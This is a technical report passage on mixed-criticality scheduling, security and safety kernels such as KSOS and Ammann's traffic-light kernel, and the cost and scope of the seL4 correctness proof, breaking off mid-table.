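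Burns and Davis (2018), in *A Survey of Research into Mixed Criticality Systems*, illustrate the possible saving with a hypothetical example. Component A is safety-critical and needs two processor cores under a cautious analysis. Component B is less critical and needs one, so the system seems to need three. But if engineers analyse A with the methods they used for B, it needs only one core. Two cores are then enough for normal operation, and in the unlikely event that A needs both, the system stops running B.

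Vestal tried the idea on data from three production avionics systems. For each system, he compared every program's longest measured running time with its allotted time. He then calculated how far he could stretch every program's running time before a program missed a deadline, first by conventional analysis and then by his own.

| System | Average margin of allowed over measured time | Gain from the new analysis alone | Gain with slicing as well |
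|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 72% | 2% | 42% |
| 3 | 34% | 2% | 59% |

Slicing means splitting a long critical program into short pieces. A program that needs 40 ms in every 200 ms might run for 10 ms in every 50 ms, so that it can have high priority without blocking other programs for long. On the second and third systems, nearly all the gain appeared only with slicing. Vestal did not combine slicing with conventional analysis, so his results do not show how much of the gain came from using several worst-case times. Burns and Davis suspect that slicing has no special benefit for mixed-criticality systems.

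The data also gives the conjecture little support. In the system that Vestal tabulated program by program, the margins were 15 to 19 percent at Level A and 0 to 48 percent at Level D. Nobody had recorded several worst-case times for the same program, so he used the measured time as the low-assurance figure and the allowed time as the high-assurance one. He called the results suggestive but not conclusive, and added that someone would have to make sure certification processes could be acceptably modified.

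### Two budgets and a mode switch

Most later work uses only two levels, HI and LO. The theory describes each task, a program that runs again and again, by five properties:

- its period, the shortest time between the starts of two runs
- its deadline, counted from the start of each period
- its LO budget, a worst-case time that engineers hold with moderate confidence
- its HI budget, a larger and more cautious figure, which only HI tasks need
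- its level, HI or LO.

*Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, by Baruah, Burns and Davis, proposed adaptive mixed criticality, the best-known way to use these budgets. The system starts in normal mode, in which every task should finish within its LO budget. The kernel times each run, and if any task uses up its LO budget without finishing, the kernel switches to HI mode, stops running the LO tasks and lets the HI tasks use their HI budgets.

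The code that times the tasks and switches modes becomes part of the certified core. In return, developers of LO tasks avoid some of the elevation rule's cost. Vestal's original analysis did not rely on the kernel to stop overruns, so even LO tasks needed worst-case times established to HI standards. Baruah and colleagues judge this prohibitively expensive.

### Checking the deadlines

Engineers check that each task's response time, from the moment it is ready until it finishes, is no longer than its deadline. In normal mode the response time is

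*R*(LO) = *C*(LO) + Σ ⌈*R*(LO) / *Tⱼ*⌉ × *Cⱼ*(LO)

Here *C* is the task's own budget, and the sum covers every higher-priority task *j*, whose period is *Tⱼ*. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, which gives the number of times task *j* can interrupt. Because *R* appears on both sides, engineers start with *R* = *C* and recalculate until *R* stops changing.

In HI mode only HI tasks run, so the sum covers only higher-priority HI tasks and uses their HI budgets:

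*R*(HI) = *C*(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*(HI) / *Tⱼ*⌉ × *Cⱼ*(HI)

A HI task that is running when the mode changes suffers interruptions from LO tasks before the switch and may need its full HI budget as well. For this case, Baruah and colleagues use

*R*(switch) = *C*(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*(switch) / *Tⱼ*⌉ × *Cⱼ*(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*(LO) / *Tₖ*⌉ × *Cₖ*(LO)

The first sum covers higher-priority HI tasks and the second covers higher-priority LO tasks. The second sum uses *R*(LO) because a switch after that time can't affect the task, which would already have finished.

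Suppose a computer runs these two tasks:

| Task | Level | Period and deadline | LO budget | HI budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LO | 10 ms | 4 ms | none |
| 2 | HI | 20 ms | 6 ms | 13 ms |

If engineers reserve the HI budget for task 2, the tasks need 4/10 + 13/20, or 105 percent of the processor, which is impossible. With the LO budget they need only 70 percent.

Give task 1 the higher priority. In normal mode, task 2 responds in 6 + ⌈10/10⌉ × 4 = 10 ms. In HI mode it runs alone and takes 13 ms. If the switch happens while it is running, it takes 13 + ⌈10/10⌉ × 4 = 17 ms, which is still within its 20 ms deadline. In detail:

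1. At 0 ms both tasks are ready. Task 1 runs first and finishes at 4 ms.
2. Task 2 runs from 4 to 10 ms, uses up its LO budget and has not finished. The kernel switches to HI mode.
3. Task 1 is due to run again at 10 ms, but the kernel drops that run.
4. Task 2 continues and finishes at 17 ms.

If the kernel had kept running task 1, task 2 would have finished at 25 ms, 5 ms late.

The switch needs its own check. With a 16 ms deadline, task 2 would pass in normal mode and in HI mode but fail during the switch. In this small example, engineers could avoid the switch by giving task 2 the higher priority. Task 1 would then finish at exactly 10 ms in normal mode and be late only if task 2 overran. If task 1's deadline were 9 ms, that priority order would fail and the switch would be necessary.

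The equation for the switch gives an upper bound on the response time. An exact answer would require checking every pattern in which tasks could start, which Baruah and colleagues consider unlikely to be practical. Their more accurate method tries each moment at which a LO task could start before the switch. In their example, this method gives a response time of 59 units, while the equation gives 90, a figure they first printed as 85. Burns and Davis also report that another group's refinement sometimes accepts systems that can miss deadlines. Such errors matter because a developer would offer the analysis to a regulator as evidence for the most critical software.

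### How the methods compared in simulation

Baruah and colleagues tested several methods on randomly generated sets of 20 tasks. On average half the tasks were HI, and every HI budget was twice the LO one. The periods ranged from 10 ms to one second. For each level of processor load, the team generated 1,000 sets and counted how many each method could guarantee. The review by Burns and Davis reproduces the resulting graph, in which the methods rank as follows, from worst to best:

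| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Criticality order | Every HI task has priority over every LO task |
| Vestal's original method | Priorities can mix levels, with no kernel enforcement of budgets |
| Static mixed criticality | The kernel also stops each task at its own budget |
| Adaptive, simple bound | The kernel also drops all LO tasks after a switch |
| Adaptive, more accurate analysis | The same rules, with each possible switch time checked |

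The last method came close to the theoretical limit for any fixed-priority scheme. The ranking held across different ratios between the budgets, shares of HI tasks and numbers of tasks.

Part of the ranking comes from differences in what the methods guarantee. With criticality order, the team required LO tasks to meet their deadlines even when every HI task used its whole HI budget, whereas adaptive scheduling guarantees LO deadlines only as long as no switch happens. The experiment also left out fixed windows like those of ARINC 653, so it does not measure what an avionics maker would gain by giving them up.

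### An assurance level does not measure importance

The mode switch makes sense if a LO task always matters less than a HI one. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, object that researchers use "criticality" to mean a program's assurance level, the importance of finishing on time, and confidence in a time estimate, though these can differ. A function at the highest assurance level might do harm if its answer is wrong but not if it is late. Importance can also change during use. When a combat drone enters a dogfight, its vision software matters more and its de-icing software matters less, but their assurance levels stay the same.

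Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, explain that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, bases the assurance level on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well people such as the driver can control it. If control is easy, the level can be two steps lower than if control is almost impossible, even though the possible injury is the same. Burns and Davis report that Esper's team and two other critics, Ernst and Di Natale, conclude that dropping a low-level function to protect a high-level one could have worse consequences.

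A program may also have a low level only because something else compensates for its failure. If the kernel drops a program that is a backup, or one of two redundant parts that together meet a stricter requirement, the safety argument is weakened. Developers told Graydon and Bate in confidence about high-level functions that depend on input from low-level ones. They justified this by designing the high-level function to tolerate missing input until a monitor restarted the low-level program. That justification fails if the scheduler drops the program and never restarts it, as in some versions of the theory.

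Esper and colleagues blame some of these mismatches on the price of the standards. Researchers who could not afford them relied on earlier academic papers, and misreadings spread from one paper to the next.

### What a certifier would have to accept

Even the two execution-time budgets are hard to derive from a standard. Graydon and Bate find that none of the common standards clearly defines how much confidence in an execution time is adequate, and that the companion document to DO-178B does not match timing analysis methods to software levels. A developer would therefore have to negotiate both budgets with the assessor.

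A larger figure also does not always deserve more confidence. Testing never overestimates the true worst case, and sound analysis of the code never underestimates it, so Vestal's conjecture almost certainly holds between those two methods. But if two analysis tools give different figures, the lower one may come from the tool with better evidence behind it. Graydon and Bate do not think this defeats the theory, because developers can use the better-supported figure for both budgets, although doing so would save nothing.

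According to Cinque and colleagues, several standards, including IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, suggest separating programs with fixed time slots. Since this is only a suggestion, other methods are possible. Adaptive scheduling does prevent a LO task from making a HI task late, which is the main concern of the elevation rule. But robust partitioning must also protect LO tasks from HI tasks, and here an overrun by task 2 takes time from task 1.

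A LO task can also harm other LO tasks, because any overrun triggers the switch. A maintenance log that loops forever wastes only its own windows under ARINC 653, but under the published adaptive rules it would stop every other LO program on the computer.

Mixed-criticality scheduling also makes incremental acceptance harder. Suppose the supplier of task 2 changes its code, and the LO budget rises from 6 to 7 ms while the HI budget stays the same. Task 2's normal response time rises from 10 to 15 ms, because task 1 can now interrupt it twice. Its response time after a switch rises from 17 to 21 ms, so it misses its deadline. With fixed windows, a changed task that still fits its window needs no new timetable, and the evidence for the other tasks remains valid.

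### Is the switch only a theoretical possibility?

Burns and Davis reply that much of the criticism is misplaced, because a high-integrity system should stay in normal mode throughout its life, and the kernel should never have to drop a task. Engineers use the mode switch in their calculations to show that the critical tasks are safe even if the LO budgets are wrong.

This reply depends on strong evidence for the LO budgets. Task 2 in the example runs 180,000 times an hour. Suppose task 1 is Level C and cannot tolerate a missed run. The tolerable rate for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the chance that any one run of task 2 exceeds 6 ms must be below 10⁻⁵ ÷ 180,000, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Ordinary tests cannot establish a figure that small. The switch is much easier to justify if the dropped tasks are Level D or E, which have no comparable limit.

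One proposed solution is to estimate the probability of each execution time. Burns and Davis give the example of a program that has a 10⁻⁵ chance of exceeding 55 time units on a given run and a 10⁻⁹ chance of exceeding 70. Engineers could then choose a time budget to match the failure rate that each criticality level allows. Graydon and Bate caution that such probabilities do not account for what engineers do not know, such as whether their tests covered the slowest path.

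### Degrading instead of dropping

Researchers have also tried to make the switch less harsh. In an abstract listed by the research portal CPS-VO, Baruah and Burns acknowledged in 2019 that the theory had dealt only with checks made before a system runs, and that many of its algorithms therefore cope poorly with overruns in service. Burns and Davis list seven ways to keep some service going after a switch:

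- let LO runs that have already started finish
- lower the priority of LO tasks
- run LO tasks less often
- skip only a limited number of their runs
- give them a shorter version of their work
- move them to another processor
- drop them in a planned order of importance.

Running task 1 less often works in the example. If the kernel starts it every 20 ms after a switch, the two tasks together need 4 + 13 = 17 ms in every 20, and task 2 still meets its deadline. Engineers would still have to show that task 1's function is safe at half its normal rate.

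The kernel can also return to normal mode as soon as the processor is idle. In the example that happens at 17 ms, so task 1 loses a single run. A more elaborate scheme tracks the extra time used by an overrun and restores normal service once other tasks have freed the same amount by skipping runs or finishing early.

Ranking tasks by importance addresses the critics' objections most directly, because designers can set the ranking separately from the assurance level. *A practical degradation model for mixed-criticality systems* describes a scheme that chooses which tasks to degrade after a single task overruns, without regard to their assurance levels. Tests on an automotive testbed supported the scheme.

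Each of these measures adds behaviour that developers must test. Graydon and Bate warn against using one mechanism for both time overruns and hardware failures. If overruns need *x* modes and failures need *y*, a combined system could have *x* × *y* modes, and developers would have to test every mode and the changes between them.

Burns has proposed renaming mixed-criticality systems "multi-model systems", because he thinks much of the research needs no exact definition of criticality, a disputed term. In his view, the essential feature of the research is that a property such as execution time has more than one value, each belonging to a different model of the system. One model might describe typical behaviour and another the worst case, with no reference to assurance levels. Researchers have already applied the approach to routing through a network with typical and maximum delays. Burns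 and Davis doubt that the new name will catch on. It would remove the confusion over importance, but developers would still have to persuade a regulator to accept each model.

### Routes into practice

Graydon and Bate suggest presenting mixed-criticality scheduling as evidence of partitioning. The developer would argue that the kernel protects critical tasks even though engineers used less cautious timing methods for tasks that can tolerate more uncertainty. This would fit the argument that standards already call for, but the developer would still have to answer the objections about dropped work.

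A simpler approach is for the kernel to enforce a time budget for each task and never change mode. In a May 2026 talk, Heiser gave the example of a critical control loop that runs for a few milliseconds every 20 ms and a less critical network driver that runs often for a few microseconds. The driver has to interrupt the control loop or it will lose data, so priorities cannot simply follow criticality. If the kernel limits the driver to a fixed amount of time in each period, engineers can add that amount to the control loop's response time, whatever the driver does. One version of the seL4 kernel already enforces such budgets, and the team expects to finish that version's proof in mid-2027.

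Avionics makers were also reusing spare processor time before Vestal's paper. He notes that in some partitioned systems, other tasks can use the time left over when a task finishes early, and that engineers often rely on this time when deciding whether less critical tasks will meet their deadlines. Such a system still reserves the full time for the critical task, so that task's guarantee does not depend on a mode switch.

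Industrial studies take the analysis further, but the examples in Burns and Davis's review show a cautious approach to scheduling. One team added the kernel's running time to the adaptive equations for a Level A engine controller. A later study with an avionics case examined how to shorten the time spent in degraded mode. However, the designers of a wind-power system that had to be certified under IEC 61508 used static partitions.

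## What can a small kernel guarantee, and what can it not?

Fixed windows and time budgets both rely on a kernel that works correctly even when the programs running on it do not. How much partitioning saves on assurance therefore depends on what a kernel can guarantee while staying small enough to verify. Security researchers took up this question in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

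### Anderson's three requirements

The Air Force's existing options were to run separate computers for separate kinds of work or to clear every user for the most secret data on a shared machine, and both were expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which draws on a panel of experts, estimated that secure sharing might cut the cost of operating the computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

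The main obstacle was the malicious user, who could write a program that attacked the operating system from inside. Testing could not show that a system would resist such an attack. Every known team that tried to break into a system had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have proved little because the team might have missed a flaw.

Anderson recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements:

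1. It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The second requirement follows the same logic as the elevation rule.

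Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but to read a file the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The mechanism was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times, so it was not tamperproof.

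The software part of such a mechanism is the security kernel. Its guarantee depends on working hardware and on other measures that identify users correctly and protect the building and the communication lines.

### Why the trusted part grows

Security usually depends on more software than the kernel. The trusted computing base is everything, hardware included, that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Schaefer, a researcher who helped write the US Defense Department's security criteria, describes in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* how this term replaced "security kernel".

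One reason was speed. Each call into the kernel makes the processor switch context, which takes time. Splitting the system into many separate programs keeps the kernel small but adds switches, so designers were tempted to move functions back into the kernel.

Another reason was that some programs need information about the whole system. A scheduler works poorly if it has information about programs at only one level of secrecy. But if it has information about programs at every level, they can use its decisions to leak secrets through timing, even if the scheduler has no bugs. The scheduler therefore still has to be trusted when it runs outside the kernel.

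The Defense Department's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, changed the requirement from a small mechanism to one of "sufficiently simple organization and complexity". Schaefer thinks the original wording confused size with simplicity. Some companies, for example, limited the length of each module, so programmers cut long routines into pieces that called one another, which made the program harder to follow.

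A small kernel can also inherit faults from its hardware. In the early 1970s a joint team from IBM and the System Development Corporation examined IBM's VM/370, a hypervisor with a small, well-structured design. The team soon gained full control of the system. Many of the flaws the team exploited were in the computer's design, and the hypervisor reproduced them for each user.

### KSOS, a security kernel for UNIX

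The Defense Department paid for several secure systems in this period. Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981) documents one that began in 1977 as a provably secure replacement for the UNIX operating system. KSOS consisted of a kernel, an emulator that let existing UNIX programs run on it, and separate programs that also affected security.

KSOS was meant to take no more than twice as long as UNIX to do the same work, but it took longer. The security checks took time, and a single request from a program could pass through both the emulator and the kernel. Keeping functions out of the kernel also made it harder to coordinate tasks such as reading from disk. UNIX had also been tuned for years.

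Switching between programs was slow on the PDP-11/70, the computer that KSOS ran on. To recover speed, the designers put more functions in the kernel than earlier prototypes had, which made it bigger. Their programming language, Modula, made it larger still because it encouraged programmers to reach data through procedures instead of directly, which helps verification but takes more instructions. The team had to keep trimming the kernel throughout the project.

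The trusted computing base was larger than the kernel because security also depended on the separate programs. One was an editor for the file that listed users and their clearances. A tampered editor could have changed someone's clearance without breaking any of the kernel's rules, while the administrator was making an ordinary correction. The team therefore wrote a special editor, whose correctness mattered to security as much as the kernel's.

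Ford Aerospace used software tools to prove that the specification of the kernel's interface complied with a mathematical model of military security policy. The company ran out of money to prove that the code matched the specification, except in trivial demonstrations, and the project ended before formal testing. The guarantee therefore covered only the kernel's design. seL4 was later the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that covered its code.

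Few comparable projects reached regular use. By 1978, according to Schaefer, most had not produced a fully working, well-tuned system. The Pentagon and other users had put two secure systems into service, ADEPT-50 and a military version of Multics, but their performance was disappointing. Fixing the flaws in a commercial operating system also cost more than any single customer would pay, and vendors saw little demand from others. Avionics suppliers had the same problem with the fixed cost of a partitioning kernel, but regulators required their customers to buy the assurance.

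### Rushby's theorem

Rushby had worked on security kernels, and in *Kernels for Safety?* (1989) he asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety in the same way. His answer takes the form of a condition. A kernel guarantees a property *P* if

∀ *α* ∈ *S*: *P*(*α*)

Here *S* contains every possible sequence of operations, by the kernel or by any software outside it, and *P*(*α*) means that *P* holds after the sequence *α*. So *P* must remain true whatever the other software does, in any order.

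The kernel must also control every variable in *P*. If an electromagnet can receive commands only through the kernel, the kernel can guarantee that no command exceeds 100 amps, but not that the magnet is cool, because the temperature also depends on the cooling system.

When both conditions hold, engineers can prove the property without examining the other software. They show that:

- *P* is true when the system starts.
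- Every kernel operation that starts with *P* true leaves it true.
- No operation outside the kernel can change the variables in *P*.

Di Vito's proof about partitions has the same structure. The saving is large because only the third step involves the outside software, and that step depends on what the software can access, not on what it computes.

The condition also limits what a kernel can guarantee. *S* includes the sequence in which the outside software does nothing, and *P* must hold even then, so *P* cannot include a guarantee that the outside software performs its function.

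Rushby therefore concludes that kernels can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but cannot in general rule out faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should. His later survey, *Critical System Properties* (1993), defines an omission failure as a component's failure to respond to an input. On an aircraft, a kernel can stop the maintenance log from overwriting the flight controls' memory and can start the flight controls on time, but it cannot make them calculate the right command.

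### A kernel for traffic lights

In *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, Ammann (1994, revised 1995) tested the idea on a traffic-light controller. The source code of such a controller can exceed 10 megabytes, because the controller also responds to sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles. Ammann's kernel has only seven operations, and the rest of the software must use them to change a light.

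During normal operation, the kernel maintains three rules:

- For any two conflicting directions, at least one light is red.
- A light stays yellow for a minimum time before it turns red.
- Before a light turns green, the lights for all conflicting directions have been red for a minimum time, the red clearance.

The first rule is stricter than a ban on two green lights, because it also forbids green in one direction with yellow in the other. A fourth rule keeps the lights flashing for a minimum time after an error.

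Each operation first checks whether the change is allowed. Suppose that a junction needs 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red clearance. The east–west light is green and the north–south light is red. The requests below come from a published program in which other researchers had found a fault:

| Request | Kernel's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn east–west yellow | Accepts | The light is green |
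| One second later, turn east–west red | Rejects | Yellow has lasted 1 second, not 4 |
| Turn north–south green | Rejects | East–west is not red |
| Later, turn north–south red | Rejects | North–south is not yellow |
| Turn east–west green | Rejects | East–west is not red |

Without the kernel, east–west drivers would get one second of yellow, and north–south traffic would get a green light with no red clearance. North–south would later go straight from green to red, which is the fault the researchers had found. The kernel prevents all of this, but the east–west light stays yellow until the program sends a valid request. The kernel can report the rejection, but the rest of the software has to recover. If the program sends a new request after 4 seconds of yellow, and requests green for north–south 2 seconds later, traffic moves normally.

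If the software crashes just after the kernel has turned every light red to begin normal operation, no program asks for a green light, so every light stays red. All the kernel's rules still hold, but Ammann treats loss of service as a safety concern in itself, and drivers who wait long enough may start to cross on red.

Rules in a kernel must also hold in every circumstance. Ammann considered including a minimum green time, which ordinary traffic needs. He left it out because the controller may have to end a green early for an approaching ambulance, and the kernel would reject that command. The rule belongs in the larger, less trusted program, where a fault could break it without making the junction unsafe.

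Traffic lights already have an external hardware monitor that watches the controller's outputs and puts the lights into flashing mode if it detects a conflict. It enforces the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction, so that delay must be short enough for the quickest one. At the example junction, conflicting traffic should wait 4 + 2 = 6 seconds. The monitor would accept a wait of 5 seconds, but the kernel would reject it because it has the figures for that junction and direction. The kernel also acts before a wrong signal reaches the street, and its record shows that the software was at fault.

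The monitor is still necessary because the kernel controls only the commands sent to the lamps. A short circuit could light two conflicting greens while the kernel's variables show one of them as red. The kernel also depends on the table of conflicting directions, so if the engineer leaves out a pair, the kernel will allow both to be green.

Ammann shows that the method is feasible but does not demonstrate a working controller. He proved the rules by hand from the specification, and the printed excerpt of the program swaps the definitions of two data types, a mistake a compiler would reject. He also assumes that outside software cannot alter the kernel's variables, which would require memory protection or a similar barrier in a real controller.

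### A safety kernel for surgery

A group at the University of Virginia tried the approach on equipment with more complicated hazards. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) propose verifying a small kernel instead of the whole application. They expected the kernel to share the computer with operating systems and display software that nobody could fully trust. Every command from this software to the devices has to pass through the kernel. Some earlier "safety kernels" instead offered protective services that the application had to call correctly, so a faulty application could bypass them.

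The group's main example was an experimental device for brain surgery. Six superconducting magnets move a small magnetic seed through the brain, while X-ray cameras track it. The other example was the university's research reactor. Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, list 42 safety rules for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor. The rules place different demands on a kernel:

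| Rule | What a kernel would have to do | What it would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Current requested for a magnet must be between −100 and +100 amps | Reject the command | The command itself |
| An X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before it is switched on | Reject the command | A clock and a record of the last command |
| If the seed moves faster than 2 mm per second, currents must be zero | Cut the current itself | The measured position of the seed |
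| The reactor's regulating rod must be adjusted at least once per second | Adjust the rod itself, or shut down the reactor | A clock and a safe way to respond |

The first two rules fit Rushby's conditions easily. The speed rule is harder because the seed's position comes from software that interprets X-ray images. If that software reports a stationary seed while the real one is moving, the kernel will leave the current on. The imaging software therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base, unless the kernel has an independent measurement.

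The rod rule requires an action. A kernel cannot make the control software adjust the rod, but it can detect that an adjustment is late and start a shutdown. This works because a simple command can put a reactor into a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state. If a kernel cut off a flight-control program that had stopped sending commands, the aircraft would be left without control. Monitors for learned controllers therefore switch to a simpler backup controller, which then needs top-level assurance too.

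Knight and Wika sorted the rules from both machines into 12 categories. The rules differed mostly in details such as limits and times, so the researchers proposed a general kernel that engineers could adapt by filling in these values. Several products could then share its development cost. The prototype covered only the six categories most closely tied to the devices. Adding the others would have brought less benefit, raised the cost and made the kernel slower and harder to verify. The application must still enforce the rules outside the kernel, so any part of it that enforces a critical rule needs the corresponding assurance.

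Knight reports in *Safety Analysis* that the group generated a kernel automatically from a formal list of rules and built it into the surgical system, where it performed excellently in tests. Wika concludes in *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* that the kernel could enforce a significant set of rules despite some component failures. Both were judging an experimental device they had helped develop, and neither compares the kernel's cost with the cost of assuring the whole application.

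Carmakers' suppliers are now trying a related approach with Linux, whose kernel is far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement. *Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux while minimizing expectations from upstream kernel* (Stoppa, 2025), a talk by an Nvidia engineer, describes adding mostly self-contained safety mechanisms to the kernel. The requirements of ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four assurance levels in the car industry's standard, would apply to these mechanisms, while most of Linux stayed unqualified. Because the mechanisms sit inside the Linux kernel, developers also have to show that a fault in the surrounding unqualified code cannot disable them.

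## What did proving the seL4 kernel correct cost, and what does the proof cover?

The seL4 kernel, unlike KSOS, has a proof that covers its code. It is a microkernel, which contains only the functions that cannot run outside the kernel. A team at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished the machine-checked proof in July 2009. The team also published how much effort the proof took, which few such projects have done.

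### Capabilities and a minimal kernel

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the kernel's size in 2009 at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in *Proof Statistics*. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), it has since grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

The kernel manages threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor), memory mappings, messages and interrupts. File systems, network software and every device driver except the timer's run outside it as ordinary processes.

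Programs access everything through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that the kernel stores for them. Each capability refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with it. A network driver might hold capabilities for its device, one memory buffer and one channel to the program that uses the network. An attacker who takes over the driver can send false data through that channel. But the driver has no capability for any other program's memory, so the kernel rejects any attempt to access it.

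The kernel also leaves memory management to programs. At start-up it gives capabilities for all the free memory to the first process, which shares them out. A program that wants a new thread must supply the memory in which the kernel keeps its record of that thread. A faulty program can therefore use up its own memory but not the kernel's, and it cannot starve other programs this way.

The team chose parts of the design to make the proof easier. Most kernel calls first check every argument without changing anything, then carry out the operation. The operation cannot fail after the checks, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished one. The kernel also keeps interrupts off while it runs, except at a few points where it checks whether one is waiting. The proof therefore rarely has to cover the kernel being interrupted partway through a call.

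### From security properties to machine code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs that connects five layers:

| Layer | What it describes | How the team linked it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Programs cannot gain authority, change data or read data without permission | Top layer |
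| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does | Proof that it has the security properties |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it, with data structures and algorithms | First refinement proof |
| C code | The kernel as programmers wrote it | Second refinement proof |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor runs | Partly automated comparison with the C code |

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Suppose threads 1 and 2 are ready to run, thread 1 has the higher priority, and thread 3 is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to choose any ready thread or the idle thread, which runs when there is no other work. Here that means thread 1, thread 2 or the idle thread. The executable specification and the C code both search the queues of ready threads from the highest priority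 down, so they choose thread 1, which the abstract specification allows. If a mistake could make the C code choose thread 3, the refinement proof would fail.

The team had to show this for every kernel operation, from every state it could start in. To do so, they defined how each state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification, and proved that every operation preserves this correspondence.

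Refinement lets the team prove many properties on the short, simple abstract specification and apply them to the code. For example, if the specification never runs a waiting thread, neither does the C code. But refinement does not guarantee properties that the specification leaves out, such as scheduling threads in priority order.

Confidentiality needed extra work because refinement does not always preserve it. If the abstract specification allowed the kernel to run either thread 1 or thread 2, a kernel that chose according to another program's secret would still satisfy it, but an observer could learn the secret by seeing which thread ran. The team therefore removed such choices from the specification. Rewriting the specification and updating the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, compared with 20.4 for the confidentiality proofs themselves.

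The proof holds whether the programs running on the kernel are correct, faulty or malicious. It therefore meets Rushby's condition that a kernel's property must hold whatever the other software does.

### The effort and its price

Klein and colleagues divide the work up to the correctness proof for the C code as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
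| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement proof | 8 |
| Second refinement proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The proof took about nine times as much effort as the kernel. Other accounts give a figure of about 25 person-years, which also includes exploratory work that the final proof did not use. Klein and colleagues estimate that building and proving a new kernel with the same method would take about 8 person-years, including 2 for the kernel itself, because the tools already exist. Trustworthy Systems estimates under 10.

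The published costs per line differ more than the effort does. They come from four accounts by people connected with the project: Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*; the 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues; *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014) by Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, a joint paper from NICTA and General Dynamics, which sold products based on such kernels; and *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by microkerneldude on Heiser's blog.

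| Cost per line | Account | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $700 | Klein | All 25 person-years |
| Under $350 | Klein | The 12 person-years spent on verifying the kernel itself |
| About $230 | Klein | An estimate for similar code, at 8 to 10 person-years |
| $362 | Klein and colleagues | The 22.7 person-years in the table above |
| $127 | Klein and colleagues | An estimate for a new kernel, at 8 person-years |
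| Under $400 | microkerneldude | Design, code and proof, described as excluding tools |
| $200 to $400 | Potts and colleagues | Verified critical code in general |

The gap between $700 and $362 per line comes mostly from the price of labour. For 8,700 lines, Klein's figures work out to about $245,000 per person-year, and the 2014 figures to about $140,000. At the higher rate, the 22.7 person-years would cost about $640 per line.

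Potts and colleagues add $362 for correctness and $78 for the security proofs to get $440, and estimate that repeating the work would cost about half as much. This roughly accounts for their range. The blog's figure is harder to reconcile because the $362 does include the tools. The blog's description better fits Klein's earlier figure of under $350.

All these figures are below $1,000 per line, an industry rule of thumb for evaluation at EAL6, the second-highest of seven levels in the Common Criteria, the international standard for computer security evaluation. At $1,000 per line, seL4 would have cost $8.7 million. The rule may come from a single vendor, since the blog attributes the same number to an estimate Green Hills made for its own kernel around 2006. That estimate also covered certification, which the seL4 figures leave out.

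Klein accepts that the comparison is not entirely fair, because verification is only part of certification and the Common Criteria deal mainly with security. Klein nevertheless considers verification the most expensive part, and thinks proving full correctness is at least as hard as proving a particular security property. The evidence from seL4 is also stronger in one respect, because even EAL7, the highest level, requires formal proof only down to the design and allows an informal link between the design and the code.

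A customer would still have to certify a product that uses seL4. According to the seL4 website, the Common Criteria also cover matters such as testing and maintenance. As far as the project knows, nobody has yet qualified Isabelle/HOL, the tool that checks the proofs, for use under DO-178C.

Student projects and an adaptation of seL4 to another processor had exposed 16 faults in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found 144 more. For example, one piece of code checked for zero to detect "no interrupt", but the hardware signalled it with the value 255. Most of the faults were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

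### Why proof effort favours a small core

In the first refinement proof, 80 percent of the effort went into invariants, which are statements that must be true in every state the kernel can reach. For example, every entry in a scheduling queue must point to a real thread. The team has to show that every kernel operation preserves this, including operations that have nothing to do with scheduling. A kernel with 20 operations and 20 invariants has 400 combinations to consider, and doubling both numbers gives 1,600.

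Heiser cites a 2015 paper by Matichuk and colleagues, *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, for the finding that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

As a rough illustration, suppose that verifying a core of 10,000 lines takes 12 person-years, and that the specification grows in proportion to the code:

| What the team verifies | Calculation | Person-years |
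|---|---|---|
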